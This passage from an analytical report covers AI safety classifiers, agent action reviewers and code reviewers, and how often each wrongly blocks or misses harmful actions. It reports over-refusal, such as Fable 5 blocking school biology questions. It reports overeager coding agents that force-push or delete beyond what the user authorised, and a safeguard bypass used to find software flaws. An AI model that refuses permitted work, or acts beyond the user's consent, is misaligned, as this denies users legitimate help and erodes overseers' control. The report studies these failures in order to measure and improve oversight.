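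The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all users, including people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. If 1% of queries are about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, the system refuses 5% of questions in those subjects. If all the refusals fall on a specialism that accounts for 0.1% of queries, it refuses half of the questions in that specialism. A biologist can't tell from the overall rate which of these to expect.

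The improvement is also smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic calculates by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first-generation design, it refused only 0.073% of real queries, which makes the drop about a third. The plain exchange classifier, at 0.038%, refused fewer queries than the final system. The final system's big advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the first-generation design did. Testers also found just one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

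### Blocking most of biology on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the most capable model it had made generally available. Until then, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked most requests about biology and chemistry and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead.

The company thought the narrow rules were no longer enough because it was worried about well-funded, expert attackers and because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. For example, the model could predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised models that researchers had built for protein work. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

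Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session contains many queries and the new figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology and chemistry. Fable 5 probably still blocked much more than the older system. If the older system refused each query independently at the 0.05% rate, it would interrupt only about 1% of 20-query sessions.

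Users complained at once. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche said that a request for secure code counted as cybersecurity work and went to a weaker model, and that the safeguards seemed to react to keywords. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

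### A test with exam questions

Complaints show that wrong blocks happen but not how often. An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. It used the first 15 in each of eight subjects and asked the model to reply with only a letter.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
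|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks must have come from Fable 5's safeguards and not from a fault in the test. One blocked question was about giraffes and natural selection, and another was about which senses detect chemicals.

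With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 80%. Fable 5 blocked 71% of the questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine combined, and 73% in virology, so on these questions, at least, it hardly distinguished schoolwork from a subject that attackers might care about.

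The test can't distinguish a poor classifier from a broad instruction, because it varied the subject of the questions but not the rules. Anthropic had instructed the classifier to block most of biology, and it did. A more capable classifier with the same rules would also have blocked the questions about giraffes.

The computer security results count against Suiche's guess about keywords. Exam questions on that subject are full of the field's vocabulary, and Fable 5 blocked none of them. His complaint about secure code may still have been right, because writing code is a practical task, unlike answering an exam question. The cyber safeguards may have been triggered more by requests for practical help than by requests for information.

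### Who is asking, and with whose permission

After the launch, Anthropic set out four categories of cybersecurity work that it trains the classifier to tell apart.

| Category | Example | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
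| Benign | Secure coding and debugging | Allow |

The prohibited category contains work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Defining the category this way builds a rough judgement of the task's worth into the rules, so the classifier doesn't have to estimate it for each request.

High-risk dual use covers much of what security professionals do every day. Anthropic accepts that the legitimate and criminal versions of this work differ only in who does it and with whose authorisation. The classifier can't establish either fact from a conversation, however much it knows about hacking, so the company blocks both versions until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.

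The large share of blocks in the low-risk category is also deliberate. Anthropic uses a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. This corresponds to a lower threshold on the ROC curve. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic then made the cyber classifier even stricter. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon reported getting it to find some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how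 many more.

According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, so blocking the technique prevented little extra harm. The block looks like a poor trade between wrong blocks and misses, but it makes more sense as a response to blame. A miss had just lost the company nearly three weeks of business, while a programmer whose debugging request goes to a weaker model can only complain.

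The classifier in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, uses a more helpful clue about who is asking. It allows users to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive it. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often don't. The clue is imperfect because anyone can download open-source code and some defenders have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

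Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports on both wrong blocks and missed harmful requests. To measure wrong blocks, the company used a language model to pick out purely defensive cybersecurity conversations from those held with older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin. On a separate set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale for recall.

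This is better evidence than a fall in wrong blocks alone, because it suggests the company didn't simply raise the threshold. But a classifier that gets full marks on this test may still have become worse at harder cases. The defensive label also came from a model that had no more information about the users than the classifier did.

### Rewriting the rules for biology

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules, or constitution, for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the new rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

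That figure counts every biology request the classifier diverted, harmful or not. It is therefore a good estimate of the fall in wrong blocks only if most of the diverted requests were harmless, which seems very likely because the launch rules covered nearly all of biology.

The company didn't publish a miss rate for the new classifier. It said only that it had checked the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. It also said that the classifier had become better at telling subtle cases apart and that the boundary had moved to let more through. Without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from each change. But allowing questions about giraffes adds no misses, so a good part of the improvement probably came without extra misses.

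Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards.

False-positive rates can also leave out wrongly blocked researchers. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when the content is outside the subject area the classifier is meant to cover. A vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus is inside that area, so blocking it doesn't count as a false positive, although this report considers it a wrong block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it also recommends that professional biologists not use the model.

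The help page also says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of past conversations, so users can trigger a block with text they didn't write. The extra text may help the classifiers recognise a harmless request, but it also adds content that they might flag.

### Whether broad blocking was worth it

The argument for broad blocking depends on how large the possible harm is. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, although it was less sure about the limits of the model's biological abilities than it had been with earlier models.

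Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 10 million questions a month and each block costs the user $20 in lost time or a worse answer, for a total of $200 million a month. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the blocking pays for itself as long as it lowers the monthly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real reduction, but a reasonable person could believe it is that large in the first weeks after a powerful new model is released.

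However, the calculation counts all 10 million blocks together, when the company could choose which questions to block. Blocking the giraffe question alone prevents no attack, however severe. Anthropic answers that the safety margin protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the boundary, which yields nothing dangerous if the boundary is well inside harmless territory. This is a good reason to block some harmless questions close to harmful ones, but a much weaker reason to block high-school biology, which is far from any weapon.

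A safeguard is also harder to keep narrow when users know about it. Fable 5 at first had a hidden limit on help with advanced AI development, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. After researchers accused Anthropic of secret sabotage, it made the limit visible and warned that users might see more requests wrongly blocked. That was probably still the right choice, because users can't report or work around a wrong block they don't know about.

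The best argument for the broad launch rules is that, according to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. During that time nobody would have had access to Fable 5, including biologists. The rules therefore did little harm compared with a delay. They still did a good deal of harm compared with launching with a better classifier, and Anthropic needed only about two months to remove most of the blocks.

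This argument gets weaker over time, and the remaining blocks may be the ones that do the most harm. A pupil whose question goes to a weaker model will usually get an equally good answer. A researcher designing a drug is much more likely to need the stronger model, and their work may also protect people from disease. The August update could therefore have removed 85% of the blocks but a much smaller share of the harm they caused.

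Better rules can't do much for that researcher, because a dangerous question may have exactly the same wording. Anthropic has instead started to check who its users are. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations in either field can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for vetted users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting provides information about who is asking, which a classifier couldn't get from knowing more biology. It is likely to work better for large laboratories that can document their work than for students or lone security researchers whose questions are equally harmless.

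## Reviewers that approve or deny an agent's actions

Unlike a content classifier, a model that reviews a coding agent's commands can read what the user asked the agent to do, so it doesn't have to guess a command's purpose from the command alone. But it still has to decide whether the request covers the command, and most of the known misses come from getting that wrong.

### How auto mode decides

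Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

Most of what the agent does never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
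- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because users can inspect them later in the project's change history.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The reviewer can't wrongly block an action that it never sees, but it can't catch one either.

For each action it does see, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent has issued. It then goes through four steps:

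1. It works out what the command would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents.
2. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards or interfering with other people's work.
3. It looks for an exception. For example, the agent may install packages that the project already lists, and it may push to the branch it is working on.
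4. It checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

Organisations can edit the rules, the exceptions and a list of trusted places. By default the list contains only the repository the agent is working in, so an upload to the company's own storage may look like a leak until somebody adds that storage to the list. These edits give the reviewer some knowledge of the situation that doesn't come from the agent.

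Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should block even if the user asks for them, regardless of the task's value. One example is sending secrets to an outside service.

### What the second stage gains and loses

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model instructed to lean towards blocking gives a fast yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same text and reasons before deciding.

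Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would approve.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

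The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the fast check's wrong blocks, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the fast check had caught. A higher threshold would also have both effects, but reasoning seems to have made the reviewer better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, even though it added no new facts. In the bell-curve model from earlier, raising the fast check's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would cut its recall to about 59%, while the two stages together have a recall of 83%.

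If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a harmful action does less than about 780 times as much damage as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes a minute of work, that threshold is 13 hours. Many accidents are worse than that, but a reviewer that stopped one harmless action in twelve would do more damage than the lost minutes, because many users would switch it off.

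The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 overeager cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This shows that the reviewer misses a real share of such actions, but 52 cases are too few to detect a modest improvement after somebody rewords a rule.

They also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample isn't random and leaves out harm that nobody noticed. The wrong-block rate comes from a much larger sample and is probably accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but only for the kind of work that one AI company's staff do.

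### What the reviewer should read

To choose what the reviewer reads, Anthropic compared three versions.

| What the reviewer reads | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |
| Tool calls and the user's messages | The version in use |
| Tool calls, the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool results | Worse on the overeager cases |

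This is the most direct test so far of what an overseer gains from knowing more about the task. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it could recognise a dangerous command but couldn't tell whether the user wanted it. Deleting a folder looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent did it by accident. Adding the user's messages fixed this, but the reviewer then missed some more dangerous actions, because it can read permission into the messages that the user never gave.

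Adding still more text made the reviewer worse. The company says this is because a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. That is plausible, but the test added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the drop. The company also published no figures for this comparison, and the test set is so small that the drop could be a handful of cases.

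The result therefore shows only that giving the reviewer everything at once didn't help it. The facts in tool results may still be useful, because they often include what the reviewer lacks, such as who owns a job on a shared cluster.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran a similar but quantitative comparison. They wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run one of the project's own tools, such as a script that copies a website to a test server. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only its job.

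The researchers gave one approver model different information about these pairs. In the versions with "observed effects", their system, Caper, first ran the command in an isolated container and listed what it changed. If the approver refused, Caper undid the changes.

| What the approver read | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
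| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the approver could read the conversation, it blocked more actions of every kind. Harm fell but wrong blocks rose, much as if its threshold for blocking had been lowered. Asking a model to predict the command's effects reduced harm further but did not reduce wrong blocks on the harmless twin tasks. The approver could tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin only when it saw what the command had actually done.

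The last two rows are consistent with Anthropic's finding that extra text can hurt. Once the approver had the list of effects, adding the conversation raised the number of harmed tasks from one to eight. But in these tasks the harmless tools damaged nothing, so the approver never needed to know what the user wanted. The conversation would matter more if the user might have wanted a file deleted.

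Wu and colleagues also ran a later release of auto mode on the pairs, with an OpenAI model as its reviewer. It blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 3.9% of the twins. The argument about overlap predicts equal rates for a reviewer that can't tell the dangerous tasks from their twins.

Running a command before judging it has limits. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it cuts off the network. A trial run also can't reveal that a customer is waiting for a branch. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, Caper cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%.

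### Why most misses are about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These actions included deletions and force-pushes (commands that overwrite the shared history of a branch).

For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes. A force-push is one way to do the cleanup, but the user did not mention overwriting history. In other cases, the reviewer treated a user's earlier, one-time approval of a similar action as standing permission. The company tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

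Danger is easier to judge than consent because it depends mostly on general knowledge. A model can learn from its training that a force-push can destroy work in any project. To judge consent, it has to work out what one person meant by a few words, and that person may not have thought about force-pushing at all.

Models can read clear permissions quite well. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an operation fixed and changed only the evidence that somebody had authorised it. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Two of the eight reviewers they tested got all 160 cases right. A content classifier with a fixed list of harmful topics allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Refunds aren't a harmful topic, so that kind of classifier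 has no basis for blocking an unauthorised one.

"Clean up the PR" gives vague permission, and someone has to decide how to handle the ambiguity. The perfect scores suggest that the problem doesn't come from an inability to follow rules about permission.

A reviewer told to deny doubtful requests can block many actions that are allowed. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a model approver with that instruction on 521 requests, using each scenario's permission rule to determine the correct answers. The approver agreed with the rule on only 61% of the requests and denied 139 that the rule allowed. The other disagreements, roughly 60, were requests it approved even though the rule prohibited them.

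Adding a second reviewer can have the same effect. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from formal access-control systems, where software can compute the right answer. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model's agreement for approval eliminated the wrong approval but also 171 correct ones.

Some wrong blocks in their experiments came from unreadable output rather than poor judgement. When the researchers asked for a detailed, structured answer, a small model failed to produce a readable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and the system treated each failure as a block. Forcing the output into the right format fixed this without giving the model new information about permissions. When a block rate is high, it is worth checking for such failures before concluding that the reviewer needs to know more.

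### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may work freely. The agent needs approval only to step outside it, for example to use the network or change files elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Like the safety filters in an earlier section, the sandbox enforces a clear limit and needs no information about the task.

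OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically sees the agent's visible messages and the tool results as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. Nobody seems to have compared the two companies' choices on overeager actions, so it is unclear whether the extra text worsens this reviewer's performance as it did that of Anthropic's.

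Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. They treat the user's decision as correct, so if a tired user approved something harmful, the reviewer is scored as wrong for blocking it and right for approving it. The remaining 0.9% is therefore not exactly a false-positive rate, although it should be close to one if nearly all the approved requests were harmless. It also can't be compared with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two companies send different actions to review.

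The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager cases. Auto mode's miss rate was higher, at 17%, but that figure comes from real incidents, which may be harder to catch. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of artificial leaks.

Some misses may be disagreements about what counts as harm. In a separate test of actions prompted by hostile text, recall was 99.3% for the most serious categories and 90.2% once the test included deletions and tampering with data. The reviewer had mostly allowed the extra cases because it didn't consider them serious enough, and the researchers often agreed with it.

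More powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. The article gives no figures for this, but it suggests a better model could reduce both errors at once. The published rates come from GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review around the end of July 2026.

### A test made of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, which covered cancelling jobs, deleting branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. Each request came with a fixed list of what the user had authorised. For example, a user might write "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" when the system contains one job that the user may cancel and others with very similar names that must keep running.

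Some of the agent's actions fell outside the reviewer's scope. These are the 160 that it did review:

| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Total | 91 | 69 |

The reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

This is consistent with the 0.4% and 17% that Anthropic measured. Most commands in ordinary work, such as running a project's tests, look nothing like a harmful action, so a reviewer can easily approve them. In the ambiguous test, almost every authorised action has an unauthorised counterpart that looks nearly the same. Suppose auto mode never blocks routine commands and blocks 31.9% of harmless actions in ambiguous cases. If one harmless action in 80 is ambiguous, it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions overall.

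The requests also depended on facts that the reviewer couldn't see. The agent can list the jobs on the cluster and see who owns them, but auto mode hides those results from the reviewer. The reviewer has to judge whether a job is the right one from its name and the user's words.

Without those facts, the reviewer seems to have relied on how sweeping a command looked. Across all the agent's actions, including unreviewed ones, misses were most common when the user had named a single target (94.4%) and less common when the request was broad (77.6%). Part of that difference comes from the mix of tasks, but it still fits Ji and colleagues' view that the reviewer treats deleting many things as risky and doesn't check whether each one belongs to the user.

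The reviewer was stricter when the stakes were higher. On production systems, which real customers depend on, its overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its rate of wrong blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Lowering the threshold for blocking is the right response to greater potential harm, but the reviewer still needs to know which service the user meant.

The exact rates are uncertain. Agents often retried blocked commands, so one bad decision could count several times, and 13 of the 22 wrong blocks came from restarting services. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The reviewer has also changed since April. Still, the reviewer didn't block clearly more bad actions than good ones, as it should have if it could usefully tell them apart in these cases.

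### Adding facts and sharpening rules

Some of the missing facts are easy to supply, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. After Apollo Research, an outside company, tested the reviewer on artificial harmful actions, Anthropic gave it both facts and new rules about sensitive data. The miss rate on those tests fell from 12% to 7%.

On the part of the test set hidden from the company's engineers, the improved reviewer caught about half of what it had missed before and missed about 2% of what it had caught before. The improvement therefore didn't come only from memorising the examples. But the reviewer received new facts and new rules together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Knowing that a repository is private should reduce wrong blocks, but the company didn't report whether they fell.

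Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, compared two versions of a set of rules and kept everything else the same. The study used 2,643 artificial tool calls and models that return a probability for each rule. In one version, each rule was a single sentence, such as a description of permanent deletion. The other version added examples and counterexamples, which made clear, for instance, that moving a file to the trash doesn't count as permanent deletion.

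For Jev 1.14, the model that Beno's company chose for its product, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Recall improved for all 23 models in the comparison, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms per rule. Three strong models kept most of the gains when the same boundaries were written as ordinary prose, so the information seems to have mattered more than the format.

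The starting figure was as high as 30.6% because small errors added up. With short definitions, Jev wrongly matched a harmless action to a given rule only about 2.5% of the time, but the system checked every action against 23 rules, and one false match was enough to interrupt the action. An overseer with a long list of rules therefore needs a very low rate of false matches on each one.

More precise rules improve an overseer's knowledge of what counts as harm, and here they reduced both types of error. The size of the gain is less certain because language models wrote and labelled the test cases, and the labels followed the fuller boundaries. A model given only the short definition was marked wrong for drawing a reasonable line elsewhere. In a real company, someone would first have to decide where to draw that line.

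## Code reviewers and what they know about the project

A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and points out bugs or security flaws before the change joins the main code. Unlike auto mode, which judges one command at a time, a code reviewer judges a finished piece of work. It usually flags problems and leaves the decision to the author, so a false alarm mainly wastes the time spent checking it. A false alarm becomes a wrong block only if the project refuses every change that the reviewer rejects.

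Some reviewers see only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. Suppose a diff removes a check that a payment isn't negative. A reviewer who sees only the diff can't tell whether another part of the program makes the same check, so it risks a false alarm if it comments and a missed bug if it doesn't. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can look for the other check, and one that can also run the code can try a negative payment.

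### What the repository adds

OpenAI tested how repository access affects code review while building the reviewer for Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

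According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers judged whether each of the reviewer's comments was correct and important. This method counts false alarms well, but it can't reveal bugs that every version of the reviewer missed. The reviewer also gained access to the repository, which provides knowledge of the situation, at the same time as the ability to run code, which is part of task competence, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

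An independent test, *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 1,505 problems, all confirmed by software engineers, from 200 proposed changes. About half of the problems were visible from the diff alone. *AACR-Bench* tested the same models with only the diff and the change's title and description, and as agents that could explore the repository.

| | Diff only | Exploring the repository |
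|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: known problems found | 43% | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: comments that matched a known problem | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2: known problems found | 47% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2: comments that matched a known problem | 7% | 10% |

The exploring versions hardly commented. GPT-5.2 did little better than if it had deleted most of its comments at random. Claude kept mostly its better comments, but a higher threshold for commenting could have the same effect. Claude lost one known problem for about every 13 unmatched comments it avoided, which is worthwhile for small blemishes but not for serious bugs.

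A lack of information can't explain the problems Claude missed when it could explore the repository. Even among problems that require knowledge of the wider repository, it found 14% when it could explore and 39% when it couldn't. The versions that could explore ran inside a different program, Claude Code, so the cause may be how that program conducts a review. Access to the repository seems to help only if the reviewer uses it well.

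Adding facts to the prompt doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models, and all of them got worse as the prompt grew from 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of information about the change. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, which is hard to believe for 500 extra tokens. The models also couldn't look anything up themselves.

### When a comment is worth making

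OpenAI wants its reviewer to make comments for which this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm does another 30 minutes' worth of damage by making the author less willing to read the next comment. Here are three possible comments, each with a 40% chance of being correct:

| | Serious bug | Minor bug | Confusing name |
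|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved if correct | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Average worth of the comment | 240 − 15 − 18 = 207 | 24 − 15 − 18 = −9 | 4 − 15 − 18 = −29 |
| Comment if the chance of being correct is above | 7% | 50% | Never |

The last row comes from setting the formula to zero, which gives a threshold of

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

The code's author has to check even correct comments, so some of them aren't worth making. OpenAI gives the example of pointing out a typo in somebody's personal research notebook.

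To use the formula, a reviewer has to know what the code is for. The same bug could lose a team days of work in a payment system and do no harm in a script that its author will run once. Teams can tell OpenAI's reviewer what matters to them in a file of written instructions. OpenAI tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Changing the instructions mostly reduces either misses or false alarms at the expense of the other, while access to the repository reduced both.

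OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Axelsson had the same worry about alarms for computer break-ins.

The balance is different for the automatic checks OpenAI uses while training models to write code. No developer reads those false alarms, so checking takes almost no effort, nobody loses trust, and the threshold falls almost to zero. A training check can also receive extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to use an incomplete description to guess what the developer wanted.

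Over-sensitive checks still do some harm in training, because a model optimised too hard to satisfy them may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. OpenAI therefore trains its deployed reviewer as a separate task.

### How much time the reviewer needs

Finding a mistake can take much less work than writing correct code, because one failing case is enough to show that a change is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying the reviewer's inference budget, which limits how much it can reason before answering. They used bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed.

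The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that a model needs to write the code. A bigger token budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. When the researchers cut the budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so a quick review may be less adequate for an agent's code.

The test set favours bugs that are easy to find, since an earlier reviewer had already found them. It can't show how many bugs both reviewers missed. It also can't show whether a new comment the reviewer makes after thinking for longer identifies a real bug or is a false alarm.

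Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used harder bugs. They took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites, that had all passed the usual tests. Stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each change at several effort levels. They had access to the repository and could run their own tests.

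| | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Here extra effort prevented many misses. It had few false alarms to prevent, because the models raised only 27 in 315 reviews of correct changes, or about 9%. This is compatible with OpenAI's result if a quick look catches the obvious bugs and the rest take longer to find.

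Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses a similar reviewer to block changes. By the researchers' count, about 17% of Django changes that pass the usual tests are wrong. With the average false-alarm rate of 9%, Opus at high effort would reduce the share of accepted changes that are wrong from that 17% to about 9%, but about 44% of the changes it rejected would be correct.

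The reviewer may not be at fault for every miss. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, and a reviewer can't be expected to enforce a requirement it was never given, even with more effort. Without those 32 changes, the study no longer clearly shows that extra effort helps.

### What authors do with the comments

Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written changes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code, even though both use the same underlying model. (A later section discusses the risks of that.)

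These figures show that authors find many of the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure the reviewer's precision or how many problems it misses. An author may ignore a correct comment about a small bug, or make an unnecessary edit because Codex can do it in seconds. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people care less about code they didn't write.

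Developers outside OpenAI seem less pleased with a different reviewer, CodeRabbit. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received replies, from 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion.

The rejection rate for all of CodeRabbit's comments is probably lower, because only about 9% of them got a reply. When a code author doesn't reply, they have often fixed the problem. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, a 2015 study of human reviewers at Microsoft, Bosu, Greiler and Bird found that 88% of the comments that code authors didn't answer were useful, compared with 49% of those they answered.

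A code reviewer can read every file in a project and still not know why the team wrote the code the way it did. CodeRabbit maps how the parts of a repository depend on each other, runs more than 25 automatic checking tools and reads past bug reports. Developers still rejected 36% of its comments about whether the code worked because the comments were invalid, such as false alarms or comments outside the scope of the change. Of its comments about keeping the code easy to maintain, they rejected 25% as invalid and another 32% because the advice didn't fit how the project does things.

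### Facts that aren't in the code

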